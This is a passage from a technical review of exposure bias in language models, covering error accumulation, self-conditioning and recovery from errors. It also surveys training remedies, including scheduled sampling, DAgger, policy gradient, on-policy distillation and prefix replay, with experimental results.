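(A caption in the paper gives greedy decoding an excess of over 70%, which doesn't match the table.)

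These figures show less accumulation than the term "near-quadratic" suggests. With an excess of 61%, GPT-2's total error is about 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation, while the classical $T^2\varepsilon$ bound allows it to be several hundred times as high for texts of this length. If the excess rises linearly from zero to 61%, the quadratic part makes up only about 38% of the total error even at the end.

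They also tested whether perplexity can detect the problem. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token on held-out text, so it depends only on dataset prefixes. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token, but only 0.40 with GPT-2's total error on its own prefixes divided by length. The first correlation is expected because the two quantities differ only by a constant. The second was computed across different lengths of text from a single model, so we can't use it to judge how well perplexity predicts which of two models accumulates fewer errors.

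GPT-2's greedy completions better illustrate what perplexity misses. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 37.5, which Arora and colleagues consider low. But when they gave it a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War, it wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, and kept repeating that sentence.

The oracle is the weakest part of the experiment. It was trained on Wikipedia articles, which don't repeat a sentence over and over, so its probabilities are least reliable on the strange prefixes where the measurement depends on them most. It also favors Wikipedia's style, whereas the GPT-2 under test wasn't fine-tuned on those articles. A long Wikipedia prefix keeps GPT-2 in that style, but its own text can drift into the style of a news report or a story, and the oracle would count this as an error even if the text was good. There may also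 be a bias in the other direction, because the passages came from the training part of WikiText-103. The oracle may have been trained on them, which could raise the measured error on dataset prefixes and make the excess look smaller.

The effect of decoding is easier to interpret, because changing the decoding method doesn't affect the error on dataset prefixes. The differences in the table therefore come from the prefixes that each method produces. But greedy decoding would produce odd text even from a model that matched the data perfectly, because people don't always write the most probable next word. The figures for greedy decoding and beam search thus mix exposure bias with the effect of never sampling. The 39% for sampling at temperature 1 is a better estimate of exposure bias.

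Text with a lower excess isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Arora and colleagues thought that temperature 1.2 gave the most coherent text, but in the continuation of the blockade passage generated at that temperature, General Grant is arrested at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

### Evidence that models recover

Three years earlier, He and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103 and kept the other half for comparison. They gave the model 20 tokens from a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens taken either from the same article or from the model's own continuation. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, which they scored with automatic measures of quality and diversity, such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences that also occur in real text. They divided the score after real prefixes by the score after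 the model's own prefixes, so a ratio of 1 means the two scores were equal.

The ratios were all about 1.01 or less, and longer prefixes didn't noticeably widen the gap. The test did detect damage from corrupted prefixes. Shuffling the words of a real prefix raised the BLEU ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, and replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones lowered the score by about 10%. The model's own prefixes were evidently much less harmful than the corrupted ones. When the model kept writing after a shuffled prefix, the damage faded, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

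A second experiment avoided the problem of an unreliable oracle by training a 4-layer model on a dataset generated by the 16-layer model. The larger model's next-token probabilities were therefore correct by definition after any prefix. The smaller model was far from a perfect copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real text against 24 for the larger one, so exposure bias could have been large. Yet its error was at most about 3% higher on its own prefixes than on the dataset's, compared with nearly 90% higher on shuffled prefixes.

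Human raters hardly noticed a difference either. They scored continuations of 60-token prefixes from 0 to 5, and quality averaged 3.61 with real prefixes and 3.59 with the model's own. Consistency with the preceding text averaged 3.93 and 3.80. He et al. had expected some gap in consistency, because a continuation is harder to judge as consistent when the text before it is worse.

The two groups' results differ less than their conclusions do. He and colleagues used prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens and got similar results at 80 or 100, while Arora and colleagues used lengths up to 512. If the excess under plain sampling grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be about 5% over the first 60. That is still higher than the 1% to 3% that He and colleagues found, but they used bounded measures, whereas a few very bad prefixes can greatly raise an average KL divergence.

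He and colleagues' tests are also quite easy to pass. An open-ended continuation has no single right answer, so a model counts as having recovered as soon as it writes normal English again, even if the content is false. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 was fluent and consistent with its earlier mistake, so it would probably have scored well.

### Is the training method to blame?

Schmidt (2019) argues in *Generalization in Generation* that researchers were wrong to blame teacher forcing. A text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so maximising the likelihood of a dataset requires training on the true preceding tokens. With enough capacity, a model trained this way can match the data exactly and have no exposure bias.

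Schmidt concludes that a model that does badly after its own prefixes has failed to generalise by some standard other than likelihood, which critics of teacher forcing rarely spell out. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two good sentences and one garbled one, none of them in the test set. All three reduce the test likelihood by the same amount, so test likelihood can't show that the garbled sentence is worse. Schmidt sees remedies such as scheduled sampling as forms of regularisation that help a model generalise by training it on more varied prefixes.

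Schmidt is right about the ideal case, but real datasets have few examples of how to continue after a model's typical mistakes. Whether to call the result exposure bias or poor generalisation is partly a matter of terminology. But if poor generalisation is the whole problem, it should shrink as models grow and generalise better, even if developers keep using teacher forcing.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, linked exposure bias to one such failure to generalise: hallucinations in translations of text from outside the training domain. Schmidt notes that a translation system depends less on its own previous words because it also has the source sentence. If the source is unfamiliar and provides little usable information, the system may have to rely on those words more, and an early mistake could then do more damage.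 Arora and colleagues object that neither Schmidt nor Wang and Sennrich showed directly that exposure bias caused the failures to generalise.

### Larger models still repeat their errors

Much larger models have since made it possible to test the effect of scale. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even when that total was wrong. For example, if the model had wrongly arrived at 57 and the next number was −64, the correct answer was −7.

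They first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out any reasoning. Nearly all got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

The longer context or the model's own errors in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, larger models did better, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.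 Increasing model size did not solve it, though it largely solved the problem of long contexts.

This counts against the idea that better generalisation will make the problem go away. But it doesn't settle the argument with Schmidt, because a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely, and a good predictor of text should reflect that. Sinha and colleagues similarly compare the effect to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which improves with size. If they are right, large models repeat their errors because they are good at predicting likely text, and the problem is that likely text is not what the user wants.

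Accuracy held up much better when Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, a reasoning mode that developers train with reinforcement learning. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the text in the most likely way, or deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, as the program did, may have helped. The researchers read the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

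Gemma3 models still made more mistakes after histories with errors when the prompt told them to think step by step. Prompts to recheck the earlier total helped at first, but the checking soon filled up the context. Deleting old turns so that the model saw only the most recent ones worked better. This is possible only in tasks like this one, where the model needs only the latest total.

Most of this evidence comes from planted errors, which may not have the same effect as a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on examples of an artificial mistake followed by its correction. The models learned to fix artificial mistakes reliably, but not the ones they tended to make themselves. A model that ignores planted wrong totals might therefore still be misled by its own mistakes.

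Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because nobody reran the same agents with the errors removed.

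### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Reasoning doesn't always protect models from errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, together with one or two incorrect solutions. They told the models to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

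| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost much less than the others. On ten problems from the previous year's competition, one wrong draft made no difference to Gemini 3 Pro and almost none to GPT-5. With so few problems, small drops could easily be due to chance.

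A warning that the draft was wrong did not restore the models' accuracy. Cheng and colleagues looked at why in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote without a draft. Even models that had correctly rejected the draft tended to reuse parts of its structure.

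The drafts came from the three best open models on each task, not necessarily from the model being tested, so most of this isn't exposure bias in the strict sense. In one experiment, however, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem and then repeatedly revised its own previous solution. Its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent solutions raised it. Other models may do better, since GPT-OSS-20B was one of those that wrong drafts harmed most.

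These results seem to contradict what Sinha and colleagues found for thinking models, but the tasks are different. The thinking models could ignore their old answers and add up the numbers again. Cheng and colleagues told the models to study an incorrect draft, which contained a whole line of reasoning that they could adopt.

### How often agents recover from their own errors

Researchers can study the errors agents make on their own, without inserting them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why some agents built on small models make the same tool call again right after seeing it fail. It also cites a finding by Yang (2026) that models make more errors on a second attempt if the failed one is still in the context. But deleting the failed attempt also removes the information about what went wrong.

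Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents corrected their own errors without help, using 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors. A different agent and model recovered from 32.8% on a set of web tasks. On the OSWorld tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8%, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

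Successful recoveries were usually quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks. Agents seem to notice some errors almost at once and others never. If they had the same chance of recovering at every step, they would have fixed most of the remaining errors a few steps later. However, some runs may have ended before the agent had time to recover.

There is some evidence that agents learn from a recovery. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. However, some types of error are easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

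An agent also has an advantage over a model that only writes text, because after each action it gets a new screen or an error message, which can reveal a mistake it wouldn't have found by rereading its own output. Even so, agents completed only 18.0% of the runs in which they recovered from some errors, about the same as the 20.6% when they recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error.

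## Training on the model's own samples

A direct remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on prefixes it generated. But a dataset has no continuations for those prefixes, so the training signal has to come from elsewhere. Methods differ mainly in where they get this signal, and a bad one can cancel out the benefit of training on the model's own prefixes.

Suppose the dataset's answer to the question about 9677 is "Yes, 9677 is prime", but the model begins its own answer with "No". The table shows what each method would teach the model to write next.

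| Method | What the model learns to write after its own "No" |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Nothing, because training replaces "No" with "Yes" |
| Scheduled sampling | The rest of the dataset's answer, giving "No, 9677 is prime" |
| DAgger | What an expert would write after "No" |
| Policy gradient | Its own continuation, made more or less probable depending on the response's score |
| Fine-tuning on filtered responses | Its own continuation, if the response passed a check |
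| On-policy distillation | What a teacher model would probably write after "No" |

### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling begins as ordinary teacher forcing, then replaces some of the true preceding tokens, chosen at random, with the model's own predictions. Bengio and colleagues gradually raised the share of predicted tokens until the model was mostly continuing its own output. The target at each position is still the dataset's next token.

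An example from Ding and Soricut's *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017) shows why this target can be wrong. The dataset's caption is "a man is sitting in the park", but the model skips "sitting" and writes "a man is in". The fifth word of the caption is "in", so scheduled sampling would train the model to continue with "a man is in in" instead of "a man is in the".

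The target can be wrong even if the words line up. Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers in the dataset, "red apple" and "yellow banana". When the program feeds in the model's own first word, that word has no connection to the answer the program has drawn from the dataset. After "red", the target is then "apple" half the time and "banana" the other half. Let $p$ be the share of true preceding tokens, $P$ the data's distribution, $a$ the first word and $b$ the second. If the model already has the right probabilities for the first word, the second-word probabilities that minimise the loss are

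$$q(b\mid a) = p\,P(b\mid a) + (1-p)\,P(b)$$

At $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the best-fitting model's answers are mixtures such as "red banana", and at $p = 0$, half are. More data doesn't help, because these probabilities minimise the loss.

A few months after scheduled sampling appeared, Huszár (2015) criticized it in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* as statistically inconsistent, meaning that it fails to find the true distribution even with unlimited data. He acknowledged that the method had contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. An inconsistent method can still help in practice, especially if most of its training uses true tokens.

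*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports another objection, from 2017, that the gradient can't distinguish local errors from cascading ones. If the fifth word is wrong only because the fourth is, scheduled sampling corrects the prediction of the fifth word without attributing the error to the fourth.

### Asking an expert about the model's own prefixes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for imitation learning. In each round, the learner acts on its own, and an expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on all of it. The aim is a low error rate on the learner's own states, which their bound of $uT\varepsilon$ requires.

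For text, DAgger would need someone to read thousands of flawed, unfinished responses and supply the next word at every position. For some tasks, a program can do this instead. In *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018), a speech recognition model trained only on its own transcripts. A program compared each prefix with the correct transcript and found every next character that would keep the total number of edits as low as possible.

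In one example, the correct transcript began "as he talks" and the model had written "as e". Continuing with "h", "e" or a space could each lead to a transcript with one error, so the program assigned all three equal target probability. Unlike scheduled sampling, this method computes the target for the prefix that the model wrote. On recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text, it reached a word error rate of 9.3%, which was the best published result for that type of system.

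The method requires one correct transcript and a simple way to count errors. A program can't calculate the best next word of an essay this way, so training for open-ended text needs a different signal.

### Policy gradient and teacher forcing side by side

Policy gradient methods, the basis of most reinforcement learning on language models, don't need to know the right next token. The model writes a whole response $y$, a reward $R(x,y)$ scores it, and the update changes the probability of that response in proportion to the score. This works even if the reward is a person's rating or some other score that has no gradient, because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ and therefore

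$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)] = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Splitting the logarithm into its tokens puts this in the same form as teacher forcing. The gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla L_{\text{teacher forcing}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t} 1\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

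$$\nabla L_{\text{policy gradient}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t} R(x,y)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Teacher forcing takes each prefix $y_{<t}$ and the token after it from the dataset, whereas policy gradient samples both from the model. Policy gradient also weights each token by the reward for the whole response, instead of giving every token a weight of 1.

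Changing the prefixes alone would achieve nothing, because a model that trains on its own unfiltered samples learns nothing on average. Training this way is equivalent to giving every response a reward of 1, which makes the expected policy gradient zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) apply this to SPIN, a method that treats dataset responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected. They prove that a simplified version makes the same expected updates as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, since the model's own samples contribute zero on average.

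Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Developers usually subtract an average reward, so that responses with below-average rewards become less probable.

A single reward per response doesn't separate the good parts of the response from the bad. If the model writes "No", corrects itself and ends with the right answer, a good score makes the mistaken "No" more probable along with the correction. Over many samples, the model still learns to prefer "Yes" if responses that open with it score better on average, but learning is slow and noisy.

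The early stages of this training were especially hard for the models of the 2010s. Ding and Soricut estimate that their tasks had between $10^{40}$ and $10^{300}$ possible outputs, and an untrained model would almost never produce a good one. Researchers therefore began with teacher forcing and switched to policy gradient later. In today's language models, pretraining takes the place of that first stage.

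Ding and Soricut's method doesn't need this first stage, and it also corrects the wrong targets in scheduled sampling. At some positions, their program takes the next word from the model. At the others, it takes the word that would add most to the reward given the words so far. After "a man is in", for example, it would take "the". Only the words chosen using the reward contribute to the expected update, so the model learns to continue its own words without learning to imitate them. The method outperformed teacher forcing on writing headlines and image captions, but it needs a reward that a program can calculate word by word, such as overlap with a reference text.

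### Fine-tuning on filtered responses

A simpler approach is to sample several responses to each prompt, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune on them with the ordinary supervised loss. ReST, for example, alternates between generating responses, filtering them and retraining. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, failed responses contribute nothing to the policy gradient, and each token of a passing response has a weight of 1, as in teacher forcing.

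The two are equivalent only while the samples come from the current model. Developers often generate a large batch and train on it for several epochs, so later updates use responses from an older version of the model.

Filtering also changes which of the model's prefixes remain in the training data. A response with a mistake passes the check only if the model recovered, so the data contain some examples of recovery. But if the model never recovers from a particular kind of mistake, every response with that mistake is removed, and the model gets no training in recovering from the mistakes it handles worst.

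### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation can help with those prefixes because a teacher model provides a signal at every token, even in a response that ends badly. The student writes a response, the teacher calculates its own next-token probabilities after each of the student's prefixes, and the update moves the student towards them. The usual loss is

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

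where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The update treats the sampled responses as fixed data. The teacher doesn't write anything, so it can process all positions of the response in parallel. The procedure is very close to DAgger, with a language model as the expert.

Liao, Dong and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with ordinary distillation on competition mathematics, where the models could run Python code. The student was a version of Qwen3-4B with an average score of 45.0% across six test sets. The teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, with a score of 55.5%. Ordinary distillation, which fine-tuned the student on the teacher's recorded solutions, raised its score only to 46.1%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 55.1%.

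Exposure bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The recorded solutions came from the teacher's reinforcement learning, so earlier, weaker versions of the teacher wrote some of them. The training signals also differed, since fine-tuning used only the recorded tokens and distillation used the teacher's full probabilities.

The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model. In *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to plan which software tools to call from a frozen copy of itself. Only the copy sees a breakdown of the task into steps and the correct list of tools. The student picks a sequence of tools, and at each point learns to match the copy's probabilities for the next one. GRAFT did better than earlier planning methods, but it also introduced a new way of representing tools, so the overall result doesn't show how much the distillation helped.

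### When the teacher becomes unreliable

The teacher is also a language model, and a prefix containing the student's mistakes may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as it is to the student. If the student has written that 9677 is not prime, the teacher might give a high probability to a false factor, as GPT-4 did after making the same mistake, and the student would then learn to justify its error.

Liao, Dong and colleagues study this problem in agents, whose prefixes are histories of actions and results. They compare the loss used in training with an ideal loss that measures the student against a perfect target on the histories it reaches itself. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of the student's own histories at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ that of the histories used in training. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the ideal loss, and let $\epsilon_t(h)$ be how much the loss at history $h$ changes when the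 teacher replaces the perfect target. Then, averaged over prompts,

$$|\text{ideal loss} - \text{training loss}| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t,\rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[\epsilon_t(h)]\Big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but may make the second large. Training on the teacher's histories should keep the second term small but leaves the student with exposure bias.

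Their compromise is prefix replay. The program cuts off a recorded run of the teacher at some step, the student writes the next action, and the teacher scores each token of it. The program then moves to another recorded prefix without executing the action. The student therefore practises continuing its own words within a step, but all earlier steps are the teacher's. The program selects later steps less often, because a student is less likely to have reached the same point by itself. In the main experiments, it selected each step 0.6 times as often as the one before.

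The table compares the two methods by average accuracy. The teacher's own score is in brackets.

| Task | Teacher | Student | On-policy distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B (55.5%) | Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B (49.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B (62.7%) | Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B (62.7%) | Qwen3-8B | 56.5% | 56.8% |
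| Search | Qwen3-4B (40.4%) | Qwen3-4B | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Search | Qwen3-8B (41.0%) | Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.0% |

Prefix replay did slightly better in mathematics and about the same in search. Liao, Dong and colleagues conclude that it helps most when the teacher and student differ greatly, but the table only partly supports this. The 4B student gained less from replaying the prefixes of the best teacher, which scored 62.7%, than from replaying those of a 4B teacher. Three of the six mathematics tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

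The 4B student also learned less from the best teacher than from the 4B teacher. Perhaps the small student couldn't imitate the larger model's way of solving problems. If the cause were unreliable teaching after the student's prefixes, prefix replay should have fixed most of the problem.

Another experiment kept Qwen3-8B as the teacher and took the prefixes from different models. The teacher's own prefixes worked best, and those from larger or stronger models made the student worse. The researchers see this as direct evidence that a teacher is reliable only on prefixes it might have produced. But the stronger models' prefixes may also have been less like the student's, which would hurt the student even with a perfect teacher.

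The most surprising result is that prefix replay worked at all, because it never trains the student on its own earlier steps. In these tasks, training the student to continue its own text within a step, with the teacher's detailed signal, seems to have been enough. The result might differ for longer tasks or ones where early errors are harder to undo.

### Recovery without a delete key

The usual argument for training a model on its own samples is that it learns to recover from its mistakes, as a self-driving car might learn to return to the road after drifting onto the grass. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, because a language model can't take back a token, so a response that opens with a false statement will always contain it.

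Cundy and Ermon addressed this in *SequenceMatch* (2023) by giving the model a backspace action that deletes the previous token. Backspacing over a mistaken "No" returns the model to the familiar prefix it had before the mistake, and the detour uses two extra steps. Ordinary text has no backspaces, so teacher forcing alone can't teach a model when to use one.

They therefore began with teacher forcing, for 1,000 updates on text and 10,000 on arithmetic. Over the next 2,000 updates, they reduced the weight on teacher forcing from 1 to 0.2 and put the rest on a loss that used sequences the model had generated. They stored these sequences and used each one about eight times before replacing it, which saved computation but meant that some came from a slightly older version of the model.

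Most language models can't delete what they have written, so they have to write out the correction, as in "No. Wait, 9677 has no factor up to its square root, so it is prime." Whether this counts as recovery depends on how the output is scored. If only the final answer matters, the false start just adds a few words. But if the task is to copy a list of digits exactly, a wrong digit can't be repaired later. Practice at continuing after mistakes doesn't help with such a task, and the model can only learn to avoid them.

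Training on the model's own samples could be useful because it shows which mistakes matter. Teacher forcing weights every token in the dataset equally. A policy gradient lowers the probability of a mistake mainly when responses containing it score badly, so it penalizes unrecoverable mistakes more than those the model usually corrects.

Swamy and colleagues also point out that sampling can't create new information about what people prefer if the reward model learned from the same preference data. They attribute the advantage of online training mostly to rewards being simpler to learn than policies. Their objection is weaker when a test, a teacher or a person supplies new information about each response.

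### Learning to correct an answer

By 2024, researchers had tried to teach self-correction by pairing wrong answers with right ones and fine-tuning a model to turn the wrong answer into the right one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared this approach, under the name Pair-SFT, with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The model answered each question twice, with no outside feedback between the attempts.

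Pair-SFT worked nearly as well as SCoRe when the task was to repair a fixed set of faulty programs. But when the model had to correct its own programs, it did worse after Pair-SFT than without any such training. It had learned to fix the recorded mistakes it was trained on, but this skill didn't carry over to its own mistakes, as with the artificial errors in *Synthetic Error Injection*. The researchers concluded that training for self-correction needs the model's own samples.

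SCoRe raised the model's score on the fixed programs from 47.3% to 60.6%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model's second attempts were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than its first. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 4.4 points, which the researchers describe as the first significant gain from this kind of self-correction. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%, and spoiled 1.4% of its correct ones, down from 15.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to leave correct answers alone, which is useful but isn't recovery from a mistake.

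Reinforcement learning hasn't made self-correction dependable, however, as GPT-OSS-20B's failed revisions of its own solutions show.

### A controlled test in document retrieval

Most comparisons between self-generated and dataset responses change more than the prefixes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the prefixes, using a small model that searches for documents. Some questions need evidence from two to four passages. At each step, the model reads the question and the passages it has found so far, then retrieves another. Any wrong passage it retrieves stays in its input for all later steps.

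With teacher forcing, the model trained only on histories of correct passages. When it ran on its own, 70% of its histories on four-passage questions contained a wrong passage by the third step, and 89% by the fourth. Across all questions, it found a missing correct passage 67% of the time after an error-free history and 28% of the time after one with an error.

Harder questions lead to more errors, so exposure bias does not explain all of this gap. To measure the effect of the errors themselves, the researchers deleted the wrong passages from the same histories, which raised the success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%. (These figures are for a slightly different set of histories.) The model's own mistakes had therefore reduced its chance of succeeding from that point by about a third.

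Their training method is a form of DAgger. Before each pass through the training data, the current model searches on its own, and the histories it produces replace half of the training examples. The correct target is easy to find even after a mistake, because it is the next required passage that the model hasn't yet retrieved. The researchers also filled that half with other kinds of history, keeping the model, the loss and the number of examples the same. The table shows how often all the required passages were among the top five.

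| Other half of the training histories | Complete evidence found |
|---|---|
| Correct passages only (teacher forcing) | 44.6% |
| Artificial errors, created once | 47.9% |
| Artificial errors, redrawn for each pass | 47.1% |
| The model's own errors, collected once | 48.4% |
| The model's own errors, redrawn from that first collection | 47.0% |
| The current model's errors, collected anew for each pass | 50.5% |

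Artificial errors gave about half of the total gain. They worked much better here than for the language models in *Synthetic Error Injection*, perhaps because they were plausible passages and each history contained as many of them as the model's own errors. Errors the model had made earlier were hardly better than artificial ones, and only histories from the current model gave the full gain.

The comparison among kinds of error is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run. In five other runs, the full method averaged 49.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so its lead over training on errors collected once could be closer to one point than two. Its lead of almost six points over teacher forcing is much larger than this variation. However, part of that lead came from the program's choice of wrong passages as contrasting examples, which depended on the history.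 When both methods used the same wrong passages, the lead was 3.8 points.

The new method helped most when the history contained wrong passages, as expected if exposure bias was causing failures. Qiu and colleagues gave both models the same histories, taken from the teacher-forced model's own searches. After a clean history, the success rate was 67.0% with teacher forcing and 69.0% with the new method. After one wrong passage, the rates were 25.0% and 35.8%, and after two or more, they were 14.5% and 29.2%.

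The new model also learned to work around errors it couldn't remove, which bears on the doubt about recovery without deletion. On histories with mistakes still in them, it succeeded 33.1% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher-forced model did after the researchers had deleted the mistakes. Deleting them for the new model raised its success rate only to 35.3%. In this task, though, a wrong passage mostly just takes up space, whereas a false statement in a response might mislead a reader even if the rest is correct.

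### Limits of the model's own samples

A model trained on its own samples can learn only from the answers it produces. Suppose the reward is 1 for answering "Yes" and 0 for "No", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3. Teacher forcing on "Yes" pushes its logit up with a gradient of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The policy gradient averages only $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, because the model gets the reward only when it samples "Yes", which happens 30% of the time. If the probability of "Yes" were 0.001, the gradient would be about 1 for teacher forcing and 0.001 for the policy gradient.

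Zhao and colleagues point out that outside data can contain behaviour that a model wouldn't reliably produce by itself. This is a good reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning, or to keep some dataset examples in the training data. In the retrieval study, training only on the model's own histories gave about 80% of the gain from training on an equal mixture of its own histories and correct ones.

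Sampling also slows training. Teacher forcing took Qiu and colleagues 37 minutes. Their own method took 60 minutes, including 32 spent running searches, and also needed a teacher-forced model to start from. The slowdown is greater when a language model has to write long responses one token at a time, or when an agent has to wait for its tools. Prefix replay avoids calling the tools during training, which made producing each sample at least four times faster.

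Finally, a weak signal can reinforce errors. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions reach the right answer by sound reasoning, 10% reach it by faulty reasoning and luck, and 70% are wrong. A check on the final answer keeps the first two groups, so a third of the remaining solutions contain faulty reasoning. A model that imitated them perfectly would always answer those problems correctly, but its share of lucky solutions would rise from 10% to 33%. It could then do worse on new problems than its training scores suggest, because the faulty reasoning might not lead to the right answer there.

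## Why treating a whole response as one action does not remove exposure bias

Papers on preference fine-tuning often describe a response as a single action: the model sees a prompt, picks a response, and gets a reward. This description is mathematically sound, but it leaves out the steps in which errors can accumulate. The model still writes its response one token at a time, and its early tokens determine the prefixes that later tokens have to follow. If it trains on responses it did not write, it gets practice only on the prefixes in those responses, so exposure bias can still arise.

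### One prompt, one action, one reward

This kind of decision problem is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player choosing among several arms learns only what the chosen arm paid out. In preference fine-tuning, the prompt is the context and every possible response is an arm. If the feedback is a comparison of two responses instead of a score, the problem is a dueling bandit.

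Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) state this formulation precisely in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Their objective is the usual expected reward minus a KL penalty, and it doesn't mention tokens. The KL penalty makes the best policy spread its probability over many responses, rather than always pulling the best arm as it would in an ordinary bandit.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the bandit formulation is appealing mainly because the learner doesn't have to explore how its actions change the state. In text, those changes are known in advance.

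Response length still affects the classical bound on accumulated errors when the whole response is treated as one action. The bound on the extra loss falls from $T^2\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps to $\varepsilon$ for one step, but $\varepsilon$ changes from the chance of an error at each step to the chance that the whole response differs from the expert's, which grows with length. If a model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong, a 200-token response contains at least one error about 18% of the time.

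### From machine translation to REBEL

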